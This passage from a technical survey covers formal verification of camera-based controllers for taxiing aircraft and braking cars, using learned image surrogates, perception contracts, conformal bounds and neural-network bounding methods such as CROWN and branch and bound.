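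Gym's images consist of flat shapes on a plain background, so the surrogate closely matches the camera. On a road, an engineer would need a mask and a rule of motion for everything in view, and even a parked car's outline changes as the camera moves past it. Estornell and colleagues say that their method suits simulation, where the state and the scene's elements are available, and that real-world use would require further guarantees.

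### Cameras learned from examples

A neural network can learn to produce images of a scene even if nobody can write down the scene's rules. Katz and colleagues did this for TaxiNet with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks train against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator estimates whether an image came from the generator or from the training data. The generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator cannot distinguish from real ones. In a conditional GAN, both networks also receive a label, which here is the aircraft's crosstrack and heading error. The generator therefore learns what the runway looks like from a given position and heading.

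The generator G also receives a few random numbers, its latents z, so it can produce different images for the same state. Katz and colleagues used two latents. They left the position along the runway out of the state and meant the latents to cover its effect on the image, such as whether a centreline dash is in view.

The joined network computes u(G(s, z)), where s is the state. It has four inputs and returns an estimate of the state, from which the steering law computes the action. The image is a layer inside the network. To keep this layer small, the researchers used a version of TaxiNet that takes greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels, or 128 numbers instead of 216,000. They also trained a plain network with four hidden layers to imitate the generator, because most verifiers could not handle the generator's original design.

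Their proof then takes four steps:

1. Divide the range of states into 128 × 128 = 16,384 rectangular cells.
2. For each cell, find the smallest and largest steering command over all states in the cell and all permitted latents.
3. Use these extremes in the equations of motion, and record every cell that the aircraft could occupy next.
4. Mark each cell beyond the runway's edge as possibly unsafe, then mark every cell that can lead to a marked one, and repeat until nothing changes.

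Every unmarked cell is safe for all images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues could guarantee that the aircraft stays on the runway from any sideways position on it if the heading error is reasonably small. In the inconclusive cells on the runway, the aircraft is near an edge with its nose pointing outward. They also showed that an aircraft starting on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees reaches a narrow region around the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there.

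The scope of this guarantee depends on the training images and the permitted latents. The 10,000 images come from a 200-metre stretch of runway in the X-Plane simulator, and Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work. During training, each latent ranged from −1 to 1. After the first verification results, they found that values near the ends of this range often produced images with artefacts, so they narrowed it to ±0.8. This removed unrealistic images, but the method does not establish that the remaining latents can produce every image a real camera would.

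They checked the coverage by searching for the generator's closest match to each training image. This check showed that another generator, which they had trained directly against the discriminator, had learned to draw only the gaps between the centreline's dashes. A proof using that generator would have left out every image with a visible dash, and nothing in the proof would have revealed the omission.

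### Following several steps at once

The cell method adds many states that the aircraft cannot reach. In each step, it combines the worst state in a cell with the worst action for that cell, even if the controller never takes that action in that state. It then rounds the result outward to whole cells, and the next step starts from this enlarged set.

Cai and colleagues reduce both errors. They attach the equations of motion to the joined network, so that the verifier bounds the next state directly and keeps track of which action belongs to which state. They call this composition. If N(s, z) denotes the next state, the state after two steps is

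N(N(s, z₁), z₂),

which is again a single network, twice as deep and with a second set of latents. Bounding this longer network in one go, which they call unrolling, avoids the rounding after the first step.

On TaxiNet, the set of states in which the aircraft finally settles covered 661 cells with the older method and 240 with two-step unrolling. The tighter two-step result needed 3,955 hours of computation, while the one-step version needed 51.

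Cai and colleagues also introduced a harder test, which has become the main benchmark for this kind of proof. A car must stop before hitting a stationary vehicle. The state is the distance d, from 0 to 60 m, and the speed v, from 0 to 30 m/s. In each time step of 0.05 seconds, d falls by 0.05 · v and v falls by 0.05 times the deceleration. One network estimates the distance from a 32 × 32 pixel image, and a second computes the braking command from that estimate and the true speed. A grid of 100 × 100 cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s, covers all starting states.

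Cai and colleagues could not verify any cells when they computed one step at a time, even cells where the car is slow and far from the obstacle. At 1 m/s the car moves 5 cm per step, much less than the width of a cell. Some states in the cell still cross into the next one, so the method treats the whole next cell as reachable, and after enough steps the computed set reaches the obstacle. Two-step unrolling verified 384 cells, and three-step unrolling verified 2,669. Simulated runs found a collision from 3,463 others, leaving 3,868 cells undecided.

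When Cai and colleagues halved the control rate from 20 to 10 decisions a second, the share of open cells dropped from 38.7% to 7.4%. The slower controller is slightly worse, with 1.7% more cells that lead to a collision. It is easier to verify only because the car moves further between decisions, so the rounding matters less. Choosing the control rate that gives the most complete proof would therefore make the car less safe.

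### The dispute over latents

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* that the latents themselves cause much of the difficulty. A GAN's latents have no physical meaning, so nobody can measure what range they should have. The researcher has to choose a wide one, and the verifier must then cover many images the camera would never produce.

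The ranges in published proofs look arbitrary. Katz and colleagues used ±0.8, while Cai and colleagues used ±0.01 for each of the four latents in the braking benchmark. According to the braking study's appendix, these latents are drawn from a standard normal distribution, whose values are typically around 1 in size. If the generator was trained on such draws, the proof for ±0.01 covers only a small fraction of the images the generator can produce.

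Geng and colleagues address this with a deterministic world model, a network that turns the state into an image without using latents. They train it to match camera images, giving the most weight to the pixels that most affect the controller's action. They find these pixels by covering small patches of each training image in turn and recording how much the action changes. The training also penalises any difference between the controller's action on the generated image and its action on the original.

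They compared this model with a GAN of their own on four systems, and measured how tightly a verifier could bound the margin by which each system meets its requirement. For a car that must not collide, the margin is the smallest distance to the obstacle during the run. The verifier returns a lower and an upper limit for the margin, and if zero lies between them, the result is "unknown". The deterministic model narrowed this interval by a factor of 69 for CartPole, a cart that balances a pole, about 3.8 for a braking car, and 1.9 for the other two systems.

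Even with the improvement, 56% of the starting set was still unresolved at the 800-second time limit when Geng and colleagues also let the brakes' strength and the car's natural deceleration vary. That starting set covered distances from 6 to 8 m and speeds from 6 to 6.4 m/s, a much smaller range than in Cai and colleagues' benchmark.

Akinwande and colleagues object that a deterministic model produces only one image for each state. A real camera takes different images from the same spot at noon and at dusk, and a proof that uses the deterministic model doesn't cover this difference or its effect on braking. They keep the latents but tie each one to a physical quantity, so that its range follows from the conditions the proof should cover.

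In their colour version of the braking benchmark, the only latent is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees above the horizon. The researchers recorded 240 drives in the driving simulator CARLA, labelled each image with the car's state and the sun's height, and used 150 of the drives for training. The network first builds a set of feature maps, which are intermediate pictures h, from the state alone. The latent z then changes their brightness and contrast:

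new h = (1 + γ(z)) · h + β(z),

where γ and β are linear functions of z that the network learns. The same adjustment follows once more on the finished image. The state therefore fixes where things appear, and the latent affects how they look. The model has only about 29,000 parameters and trains in half a minute.

A proof over the full range of this latent covers every height of the sun that the model can represent. It doesn't cover rain, fog, dirt on the lens or a different road, because none of these varied in the training data. The proof also covers some impossible cases, such as the sun moving from the horizon to the zenith within a twentieth of a second, because the analysis lets the latent take a new value at every step. The result is still sound, but the bounds are looser than they would be if the sun were fixed.

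The two groups' results are compatible. Geng and colleagues showed that latents without a physical meaning loosen the bounds, but did not test physical ones. Akinwande and colleagues compared their model only with GANs, so nobody has measured how much adding a physical latent loosens the bounds on the same system. One image per state may be a fair description for a robot in a warehouse with constant light, but it is not for a car, and Geng and colleagues expect large changes in lighting to cause trouble.

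### Results on the braking benchmark

Akinwande and colleagues also wrote a verification procedure that first simulates thousands of runs from each cell and marks the cell as falsified if any run ends in a collision. For the remaining cells, it computes forward reachable sets, splitting a cell into smaller pieces when the sets are too loose. If this fails, it follows the forward set only part of the way, then works backward from the obstacle to show that no state in the set can reach it. This combination decided 3,774 of the 6,536 cells they tried to verify in the greyscale version, while unrolling in the style of Cai and colleagues decided three.

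The table gives the results for all 10,000 cells.

| Study | Images and surrogate | Decisions per second | Verified | Falsified | Open | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | greyscale, GAN | 20 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Akinwande and colleagues | greyscale, same GAN | 20 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Cai and colleagues | colour, larger GAN | 10 | 5,707 | 3,517 | 776 | 3,609 |
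| Akinwande and colleagues | colour, world model | 20 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The computing times are only roughly comparable. Cai and colleagues added up times from different machines, and they report the 374 hours for the version that makes 10 decisions a second. Akinwande and colleagues spent about 1,030 of their 1,043 hours on the cells that the earlier study had left unresolved.

The two colour results concern different systems. Akinwande and colleagues used their world model instead of the larger GAN because the verification problem with the GAN did not fit in their graphics card's memory. They also replaced the original perception network, which uses attention layers, with a simpler convolutional one. They had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 open cells, and they estimate that the whole grid would take about 3,600 GPU-hours. They say that nobody had reported results for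 the colour version, but this is true only at 20 decisions a second.

The counts are also less impressive than they look, because the outcome in many cells does not depend on the camera. With the constants Akinwande and colleagues took from the benchmark, the car slows by 2.53 m/s² with no braking and by 7.93 m/s² with full braking. From 10 m/s it stops within about 20 m even if the controller never brakes, and from 30 m/s it needs about 57 m even if the controller brakes fully from the start. By this arithmetic, roughly 3,800 cells are safe whatever the image shows, roughly 3,300 contain states from which no controller could stop in time, and only about 2,900 are cells where the image can change the outcome.

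Cai and colleagues verified 2,669 cells at 20 decisions a second, fewer than the 3,800 that need no working camera. This shows how many cells their rounding to whole cells left unverified. The complete greyscale result is the real advance because it includes some 2,700 verified cells in which the image matters. In the colour version, the open cells are probably almost all among the 2,900 in which the image matters, because cells that are safe under any braking command are easy to verify. If so, more than half of those 2,900 were still open.

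### A proof about the surrogate

With any learned surrogate, the proof covers only the images that the surrogate produces, and no theorem connects these to the images that the camera produces. Cai and colleagues, Geng and colleagues, and Akinwande and colleagues all acknowledge this. If the surrogate cannot generate glare, for example, a car with a complete proof could still collide in glare.

Researchers therefore measure fidelity, the agreement between generated images and images that they held back from training. Root mean square error, or RMSE, is the typical difference in brightness per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows, and equals 1 for identical images. Akinwande and colleagues report these values:

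| Scene | Surrogate | Parameters | RMSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | GAN of Katz and colleagues | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | world model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, greyscale | GAN of Cai and colleagues | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, greyscale | world model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN of Cai and colleagues | 3,860,000 | 0.191 | 0.489 |
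| Braking, colour | world model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The world models do better than the GANs in every comparison, though the braking comparison gives them an advantage. The colour world model received the true height of the sun for every test image, while the GANs' latents stayed at the middle of their range. The GANs' training images are also unpublished, so nobody can check whether they showed the same road and light. Even the best braking model is off by about 30 of 255 brightness levels per pixel. The only complete braking proof relies on the greyscale GAN, which reproduces the scene's average brightness but loses most of its structure.

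A small pixel error doesn't guarantee that the controller will act the same way on a generated image as on the original. Geng and colleagues trained their model with and without the penalty on differing actions. For MountainCar, a task in which a car must climb a hill, the model without the penalty had the lower pixel error but the higher action error, which is the average difference between the controller's actions on generated and original images. Its action error was 0.248, compared with 0.018 for the model with the penalty, and its simulated runs strayed from the original ones by 3.05% of the range of states, compared with 0.07%.

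Action error is the more relevant measure for a proof about one particular controller, but it can stay low while the images deteriorate badly, as happened when Geng and colleagues gave the penalty a very large weight. They remark that such a model fits the controller rather than the camera, so it would be of little use after any change to the controller.

A model with small action errors on single images can also be inaccurate over a whole run, because errors in a closed loop can add up. In the braking system, the deterministic model's action error was about a fifth of the GAN's, but its runs strayed from the original ones by 4.45% of the range of states, nearly as much as the GAN's 5.26%.

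All of these measures are averages over test images, so they can hide large errors in the few most dangerous states, as a network's accuracy score can. They also compare one generated image with one original at a time, so they don't show whether the surrogate can generate every image the camera might deliver. The nearest-image search by Katz and colleagues addresses that question, but only for images already recorded.

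To extend a proof from the surrogate to the real camera, an engineer would need a limit on how much the controller's actions differ between the two, and that limit would have to hold in every state and under all the conditions the proof is meant to cover. A perception contract states such a limit as an assumption about the estimated state, but someone must still show that the assumption holds. Geng and colleagues suggest a statistical limit on how far the surrogate's runs may differ from the real ones, but leave it to future work.

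The "original" images in these comparisons also come from simulators (X-Plane for taxiing, CARLA for braking and Gym for the rest), so even a perfect score would show only that the surrogate reproduces the simulator. Akinwande and colleagues propose to train their world models on recordings from physical cameras next. These recordings lack CARLA's exact labels, so the researchers would first have to measure the car's state in each image, along with every condition they want to use as a latent variable.

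## Deciding which images and which perception errors a proof must cover

Before a program can verify a perception network, an engineer has to define which inputs the proof covers and which outputs are acceptable. If the engineer uses a perception surrogate, the proof covers whatever images the surrogate can produce. Otherwise, the engineer can describe a set of images directly, or leave images out of the proof and bound the error of the state estimate instead.

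### Why nobody can write down the set of images

TaxiNet's camera image is an array of 216,000 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so about 10^520,000 different arrays are possible. Katz and colleagues shrank the image to 8 by 16 grey pixels, which still allows about 10^308 arrays. Nearly all of the arrays at either size look like random static.

A proof that covers every possible image would be useless. An image of random static has no true crosstrack error, so no estimate is right or wrong for it. If the engineer includes such images, the verifier has to assume that the network may return almost any estimate at any moment, and the proof fails even for a good controller.

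The engineer therefore needs a rule that separates runway images from all others and gives the aircraft's true position for each one. People can sort the images by eye, but nobody has written a formula for it. A second network could also sort them, but its mistakes would then determine what the proof covers. Mitra and colleagues similarly argue that it is unrealistic to define a lane marking by the colours of its pixels, but easy to require that a lane detector report the car's distance from the centre of the lane to within a given error.

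### Small changes to one image

Most proofs about image networks avoid the problem by starting from one recorded image whose correct answer is known. They cover every array of pixel values in which each pixel differs from the original by at most a small amount ε. This set is called a ball around the image, and a network is locally robust if its answer stays acceptable throughout the ball. The ball has an exact formula, and if ε is small, the original's correct answer is also correct for every other array in the ball.

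Changes in weather, lighting or viewpoint move an image far outside such a ball. Suppose a painted line has a brightness of 200 and the asphalt beside it 100, and a proof allows each pixel to change by up to 2. A cloud that dims the scene by 30% lowers the line to 140 and the asphalt to 70. If the camera moves a few centimetres sideways, some pixels at the edge of the line change by 100.

Enlarging the ball doesn't help. At ε = 50 it still excludes the cloudy image, in which the line's brightness is 60 lower, but it includes an array in which the line and the asphalt both have a brightness of 150. No network could find the line in that array, so the property is false for every useful network.

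The ball covers small, independent changes to each pixel. A cloud changes all the pixels together by a large amount, so a proof about the ball implies little about that change. The proof also covers only one recorded image, and a moving robot receives several new ones each second.

### A requirement for a keypoint detector

Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, use a more realistic set of images and derive the acceptable outputs from a task. Their network marks 23 known points on a parked aeroplane in an image, perhaps including the nose or a wingtip. A geometric calculation then uses these points to find the aeroplane's position and orientation relative to the camera.

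Luo and Liu first limit the error in that final result, allowing 10 degrees about each axis and 4, 4 and 20 m along the three axes, all multiplied by a factor α that makes the requirement stricter or looser. They then use a linear approximation to convert these limits into limits on the errors in the 23 points. The converted limits apply to the points jointly, since an error in one point may be harmless or harmful depending on the errors in the others.

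One method covers every blend of a photograph and altered versions of it with people or vehicles pasted in. The verifier computes an over-approximation of the network's heat maps, which show how likely each pixel is to be a given point. An optimisation program then searches for heat maps whose brightest pixels break the joint limits. If there are none, the network meets the requirement for every blend.

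The results below use one altered version per photograph. The sampling columns count the photographs for which 100 random blends produced no violation.

| Factor α | Object beside the aeroplane: proved | Sampling | Object covering part of it: proved | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 199 of 200 | 200 | 187 of 196 | 196 |
| 0.5 | 196 of 198 | 198 | 182 of 195 | 195 |
| 0.2 | 136 of 190 | 190 | 122 of 190 | 183 |
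| 0.1 | 10 of 97 | 86 | 6 of 97 | 74 |

An earlier method that checked each point separately proved nothing at α = 0.5 or below, so the joint limits make a large difference. The gap between proof and sampling at α = 0.1 is made up of undecided cases, where the over-approximation may be too loose or sampling may have missed a violation.

The sets of images are still small. With one altered version, the set is a gradual fade between two pictures, and it doesn't include the same person standing a metre further left. With four altered versions that cover part of the aeroplane, the number proved at α = 1 falls to 65 of 126. Luo and Liu tested brightness changes of only one or two levels out of 255, much less than a passing cloud causes. The network's input is 64 by 64 pixels.

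A proof of this kind also does not yet establish anything about a moving vehicle. In *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, Wang, Huang and colleagues propose bounding how much a perception network's output can change when its input changes, then using that bound in the safety analysis of the controller. But the bound covers only the input changes that the engineer has described, so the engineer must still decide which images to include.

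### Limiting the error of the estimate

If the controller uses a separate state estimate, the engineer can leave the pixels out of the proof. For TaxiNet, let e_p be the error in the estimated crosstrack position and e_h the error in the estimated heading. The steering law becomes

u = tan(−0.74 (p + e_p) − 0.44 (h + e_h)).

The camera, weather and network now affect the aircraft only through the perception errors e_p (crosstrack) and e_h (heading). Suppose |e_p| is at most 2 m, |e_h| is at most 5 degrees, and both errors are constant. A constant crosstrack error shifts the aircraft's resting position by the same distance, and a constant heading error shifts it by 0.44/0.74 m per degree. The largest possible shift is therefore 2 + (0.44/0.74) × 5 = 5.0 m, well inside the 10 m limit.

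This calculation gives only the resting position under constant errors. Real errors change with every image, and changing errors can push the aircraft further than constant ones. Suppose an engineer cuts the heading coefficient from 0.44 to 0.05. This reduces the largest shift in resting position that constant errors of the same size can cause to 2.3 m. But the heading term also stops the aircraft from swinging past the line, so weakening it this much makes the aircraft weave from side to side. If both errors change sign about every 12 seconds, in time with the weaving, each swing is wider than the last. In the small-angle model, an aircraft that starts on the centreline is more than 10 m away from it after about 50 seconds.

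With the original coefficients, the worst excursion in the same model is still 5.0 m when the errors change over time, provided the aircraft starts on the line and parallel to it. An engineer can't distinguish these two cases by looking at the resting positions. The analysis has to consider every starting state and every sequence of errors within the limits, which is a reachability problem.

Lin and colleagues use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and treat perception errors as worst-case disturbances. For TaxiNet's steering law, the worst error is always at one end of the permitted range, so the program only has to choose its sign, and handling the errors this way doesn't make the analysis more conservative.

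The limits on perception error came from TaxiNet's errors on test images from the X-Plane simulator. For an aircraft starting on the centreline and parallel to it, the analysis proved 20 seconds of safe taxiing when the limits were wide enough to contain 99.68% of the observed errors. At 99.7%, the aircraft could leave the runway. By varying the steering law's two coefficients, Lin and colleagues then found versions that remain safe at 99.7%. They also found one with a large crosstrack coefficient that over-corrects when the position estimate is wrong and steers the aircraft off the runway.

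At ten images a second, a 20-second run uses 200 images. With 99.68% coverage, 47% of runs would contain at least one error outside the limits if the errors were independent, and the proof wouldn't apply to those runs. Most of them would probably still end safely, since one bad image rarely moves the aircraft far.

Random simulation is a poor substitute for the worst-case calculation because random errors seldom occur in the order that does the most harm. In a second case study, on a rover, Lin and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations from each grid state, with random errors, and still missed many unsafe states that their method identified.

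### Perception contracts

A single error limit for all states is often too crude, because a camera that works well near the runway may work badly far away from it. A perception contract lets the limit depend on the state. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it as a function M that assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of permitted estimates, and it must meet two conditions:

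- Conformance: in every state and under every condition covered, the estimate from the real camera and network lies in M(x).
- Correctness: the closed loop stays safe if the controller may receive any estimate in M(x) at each step.

Together they imply that the real system is safe. Correctness involves only M, the controller and the equations of motion, so engineers can prove it with conventional tools.

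Li, Yang and colleagues applied this to an aircraft that lands by camera. The aircraft, whose state has six variables, starts its approach 2.3 km from the touchdown point at a height of 120 m and must stay inside a series of shrinking boxes. A network finds known points on the runway, and a geometric calculation estimates the aircraft's position and orientation from them. The conditions are ambient light brightness and sun angle.

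Their algorithm samples states and conditions, runs the actual perception software on the resulting images, and fits M to the estimates. One regression predicts the centre of M(x), and another predicts a radius large enough to contain a chosen share of the estimates. The algorithm then computes the reachable set with M in place of the camera and network. If part of that set lies outside the boxes, it splits the starting states into smaller groups, removes the conditions with the largest errors, fits a new M and tries again.

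After 12 such rounds, the algorithm had a contract under which the landing was provably safe. On 40,000 samples, 92.4% of the estimates conformed to the contract. The aircraft stayed inside the boxes in all 30 simulated landings under the remaining conditions, but left them in eight of ten landings under the conditions the algorithm had removed.

Conformance is the weak part, because the theorem requires every estimate to lie in M(x) and 7.6% of the samples did not. Conformance was higher during the simulated landings, at 98.6%, but an average of about 14 estimates per landing still fell outside the contract. Only one of the 30 landings left the computed reachable set, so the controller evidently recovered from most of these errors. This is useful evidence about the controller, but it comes from testing, and the proof doesn't cover these recoveries.

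The statistical argument also has a gap. Li, Yang and colleagues infer from about 34,000 samples, with 99.9% confidence, that conformance is at least 90%. They use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the difference between a sample average and the true average. The inequality applies only if the contract was fixed before the sampling, but their algorithm fits the contract to the same samples.

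### Assumptions derived from the safety requirement

An engineer can also start from the safety requirement and work out which perception errors the rest of the system can tolerate. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) automates this for systems with a finite number of states. The method first checks that the system is safe when perception is perfect. It then allows perception to return anything and computes the weakest assumption about the network's outputs that keeps the system safe, meaning the one that excludes no harmless behaviour.

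A toy version of TaxiNet divides the runway into five lanes, numbered −2 to 2 from left to right. In each step, the aircraft moves one lane to the right if the network outputs a negative number, moves one lane to the left if it outputs a positive number, and stays in its lane if it outputs 0. The weakest assumption that keeps the aircraft on the runway is that the network never outputs a negative number in lane 2 or a positive number in lane −2. Every other mistake is harmless, including outputting 0 in lane 2.

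Such a rule is useful for training and testing a network because it identifies the errors that matter. But a monitor on the aircraft can't apply it, since it has no access to the true lane. The method therefore also produces assumptions about the estimates alone. In the toy example, an aircraft that starts in the centre lane stays on the runway as long as the numbers of negative and positive reports never differ by more than two. A monitor can count the reports and intervene before one that raises the difference to three takes effect.

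Mitra and colleagues describe applying the method to an aircraft that follows a centreline. The guarantee doesn't depend on which network the aircraft uses, because the network isn't part of the analysis. For the same reason, the analysis can't show that a given network meets the assumption. Unless someone shows this separately, safety depends on the monitor and on what the aircraft does after an alarm.

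### Probabilities from a confusion matrix

If some errors are too harmful to allow and too common to rule out, the engineer can calculate how often they will cause a failure. The calculation starts with a confusion matrix, a table that shows how often the network reports each possible class for each true class on a labelled set of images. The engineer treats these frequencies as probabilities and replaces the camera and network with a model that picks an estimate at random according to them. Combining this model with the controller and the equations of motion gives a Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one. Programs called probabilistic model checkers, such as PRISM and Storm, can then compute the probability that the system ever reaches the unsafe set.

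In the five-lane example, suppose the network mistakes the centre lane for a neighbouring lane in 10% of images and reports the wrong side of the runway in 2% of images from the other lanes. An aircraft in the centre lane leaves the runway within three steps only if the network makes three mistakes in a row in the same direction. The probability of this is 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.00004, or one in 25,000.

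The multiplication assumes that each mistake is independent of the previous one once the lane is known. Consecutive images are nearly identical, so a shadow that causes one mistake will probably cause another. If every mistake lasted for three images, the probability would be 0.1, which is 2,500 times higher. A confusion matrix doesn't record how long mistakes last.

According to Mitra and colleagues, researchers have applied this approach to centreline tracking and to a car approaching a pedestrian. In the pedestrian study, the matrix depends on the distance to the object, because detectors make more mistakes far away. The centreline study adds confidence intervals to allow for the limited number of test images. Neither addition corrects for test images that don't represent the conditions of use.

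### Whether data can support an error bound

All of these methods need a claim about how the real camera and network behave, and critics object that this claim is based on a sample. Mitra and colleagues accept that network verifiers can't prove a perception contract. A verifier relates a network's output to its input, whereas a contract relates the output to the true state, which is not part of the input. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) also describes conformance as something researchers check empirically, because the perception software and its dependence on the surroundings are too complex.

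Conformal prediction replaces the informal check with a precise statistical guarantee. An engineer records the perception errors of N trial cases, sorts them from smallest to largest, and uses the error at rank

k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up,

as the bound. The error in a new case then stays within the bound with probability at least 1 − α. With 1,500 cases and α = 0.05, the bound is the 1,426th smallest error. The guarantee holds for any network and any distribution of errors.

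Conformal prediction requires exchangeability, meaning that the trial cases and the new case are equally likely to occur in any order. The new error is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Images from a single run are not exchangeable, because each depends on the one before. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats a whole run as one case and uses its largest error. It also divides the states into regions and computes a separate bound for each, since errors are often much larger in some states than in others.

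They tested this on Mountain Car, a hill-climbing task, with a network that estimates the car's position from blurred images. They used 500 simulated runs to choose the regions and 1,500 others to compute the bounds, which avoids fitting and checking on the same data. A reachability program then turned the bounds into sets that should contain the whole run with 95% probability. With seven regions, these sets were 21% smaller in total than the best result from a method whose bounds vary with time rather than by region, but they took 256 hours to compute, compared with 48. The errors stayed within the bounds in 95.2% of 2,000 further runs.

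The guarantee held even though the network was trained on images without blur. The runs were still exchangeable, because those used to compute the bounds had the same blur as those used to test them. If the blur had appeared only after the engineers computed the bounds, the guarantee would not have applied. It would also no longer apply if they changed the controller, because the car would then pass through different states.

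With N trial runs, α, the limit on the probability that a run's errors exceed the bound, can't be smaller than 1/(N + 1). So 1,500 runs can't support a claim stronger than about 99.93%, and a claim that errors exceed the bound in at most one run in a million needs about a million runs.

End-to-end controllers produce no state estimate, so there is no estimation error to bound. Confident reachability, developed by Geng, Dutta, Ruchkin and others, instead trains small networks that take the state as input to imitate the image-based controller. A reachability program analyses these networks, and the method then widens the result by a statistical bound on the difference between them and the original controller. This bound also depends on the sampled runs being representative.

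Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, use statistics only for the starting states. These are easy to sample, whereas nobody knows how to sample all the lighting and scenery that a robot might meet. For each sampled starting state, a verifier checks every image that a learned generator can produce. If V of N starting states pass, then with confidence 1 − δ the probability that a new run is safe is at least

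V/N − √(ln(2/δ) / (2N)).

Ma and colleagues used 2,000 starting states. Even if all of them pass, the guaranteed probability at 95% confidence is 97.0%, because the square-root term subtracted from the pass rate is 0.030.

The worst-case half of the guarantee assumes that, for every state and every real condition, the generator can produce an image within a distance ε of the true one. Ma and colleagues justify this assumption by the amount of training data and the flexibility of the generator, so the step from surrogate to camera remains unproved, as in other proofs with learned surrogates. One of their three test systems is a physical model car at one-tenth scale. For this car, they took a generator trained in the CARLA simulator and adjusted it using 400 hand-labelled photographs. The images are greyscale and only 8 by 16 pixels.

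### Restricting the conditions of use

Engineers can also exclude the conditions under which perception fails and claim safety only for the rest. The landing study does this automatically, and the set of conditions that remains has an irregular shape. Li, Yang and colleagues found that the perception software generally fails in dim ambient light, but that the sun at certain angles can compensate. In nearly normal ambient light, the same angles cause glare that hides the runway's features. An engineer who tested ambient light and sun angle separately could easily miss this interaction.

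In the second case study, a drone with 12 state variables flies through a series of gates in fog and changing light. After 23 rounds, the algorithm proved the flight safe only for the conditions that remained, which were close to clear air and full light, and with a conformance target of just 70%. Outside those conditions, the drone broke the requirement in 19 of 20 simulated flights.

Restricting the conditions doesn't prove the contract. Li, Yang and colleagues note that their results make sense only if the conditions in use follow the same distribution as the samples. Their landing study varied light and sun angle, so a wet runway would be outside its scope.

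The restriction is also only useful if the robot can detect when it no longer applies. A clock and a map give the angle of the sun, and a light sensor measures brightness, but glare and dirt on the lens are harder to measure independently of the camera. Tesla's software for detecting degraded images, which NHTSA is investigating, has to solve this problem. A perception contract can't detect this by itself, because checking whether an estimate lies in M(x) requires the true state x. Mitra and colleagues describe using the contract in reverse, by computing all the true states that could have led to the current estimate and choosing a recovery action based on those states. But if glare has pushed the estimate outside the contract, the true state may not be among them.

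## Why bounds on image-processing networks become loose or costly

Once an engineer has decided which images a proof must cover, a verification program has to find limits on the network's output that hold for all of them. Quick methods give loose limits, and tightening them takes more computing time. Both problems get worse as networks grow, and a closed loop amplifies any looseness from one image to the next.

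### How a verifier bounds a network

A network alternates between linear steps, which multiply numbers by fixed weights and add them up, and nonlinear steps, most often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Linear steps are easy to bound. The trouble comes from unstable ReLU units, whose input can be either positive or negative within the set under analysis. A very small function shows how the methods deal with them:

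y = ReLU(x) − 0.5x, with x between −1 and 1.

For positive x this equals 0.5x, and for negative x it equals −0.5x, so y always lies between 0 and 0.5.

**Interval propagation** finds the lowest and highest value of each quantity separately. Suppose y = ReLU(x) − 0.5x, with x between −1 and 1. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and −0.5x lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the method bounds y between −0.5 and 1.5. This range is four times as wide as the true one, which is 0 to 0.5. y can't reach 1.5 because that would require both ReLU(x) = 1, which happens only at x = 1, and −0.5x = 0.5, which happens only at x = −1.

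**Linear relaxation** avoids this by keeping x in the calculation. It encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. If the unit's input lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

α·x ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u·(x − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any slope from 0 to 1. In the example the upper line is 0.5x + 0.5. Subtracting 0.5x leaves 0.5, which is the exact upper limit. The lower line gives y ≥ (α − 0.5)·x. With α = 0.5 the lower limit is 0, again exact, but with α = 0 or α = 1 it is only −0.5.

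CROWN, the best-known method of this type, starts at the network's output and works backwards, replacing each layer with its lines until only the inputs remain. A program built on it, α,β-CROWN, also searches for good slopes for those lines. Li and colleagues estimate that one backward pass takes about as much computation as a gradient, the basic operation in training. But each unit's lines depend on its l and u, and the tightest way to find those is to run another backward pass for that unit. If a perception surrogate produces a 96-by-96-pixel image, the image layer alone needs 9,216 passes.

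**Star sets** describe the possible values as a polytope and record how each value depends on the inputs. An approximate star set keeps both lower bounds on a ReLU, 0 and x, so there is no slope to choose, but the program must solve a linear optimisation problem for each bound it needs. An exact star set splits in two at every unstable unit, so 30 unstable units can produce a billion pieces.

**Mixed-integer encoding** is also exact. It gives each unstable unit an extra variable b, which must be 0 or 1, and describes the unit's output r by four inequalities:

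r ≥ 0, r ≥ x, r ≤ u·b, r ≤ x − l·(1 − b).

Some verification methods describe each ReLU, with input x and output r, using constraints and a variable b that is either 0 or 1. If b is 1, the constraints force r to equal x, and if b is 0, they force r to equal 0. An optimisation program then searches the combinations of zeros and ones across the network. Li and colleagues find that such methods usually scale poorly because they make little use of the parallel computing power of graphics cards.

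**Branch and bound** starts with a bound on the whole set that is quick to compute. If the result is inconclusive, it splits the set and bounds each part, repeating until every part is decided or time runs out. It can split the range of an input or split an unstable unit into its positive and negative cases. In the example, a split at x = 0 makes the ReLU linear on each side, so the relaxation becomes exact. A graphics card can process tens of thousands of parts at once.

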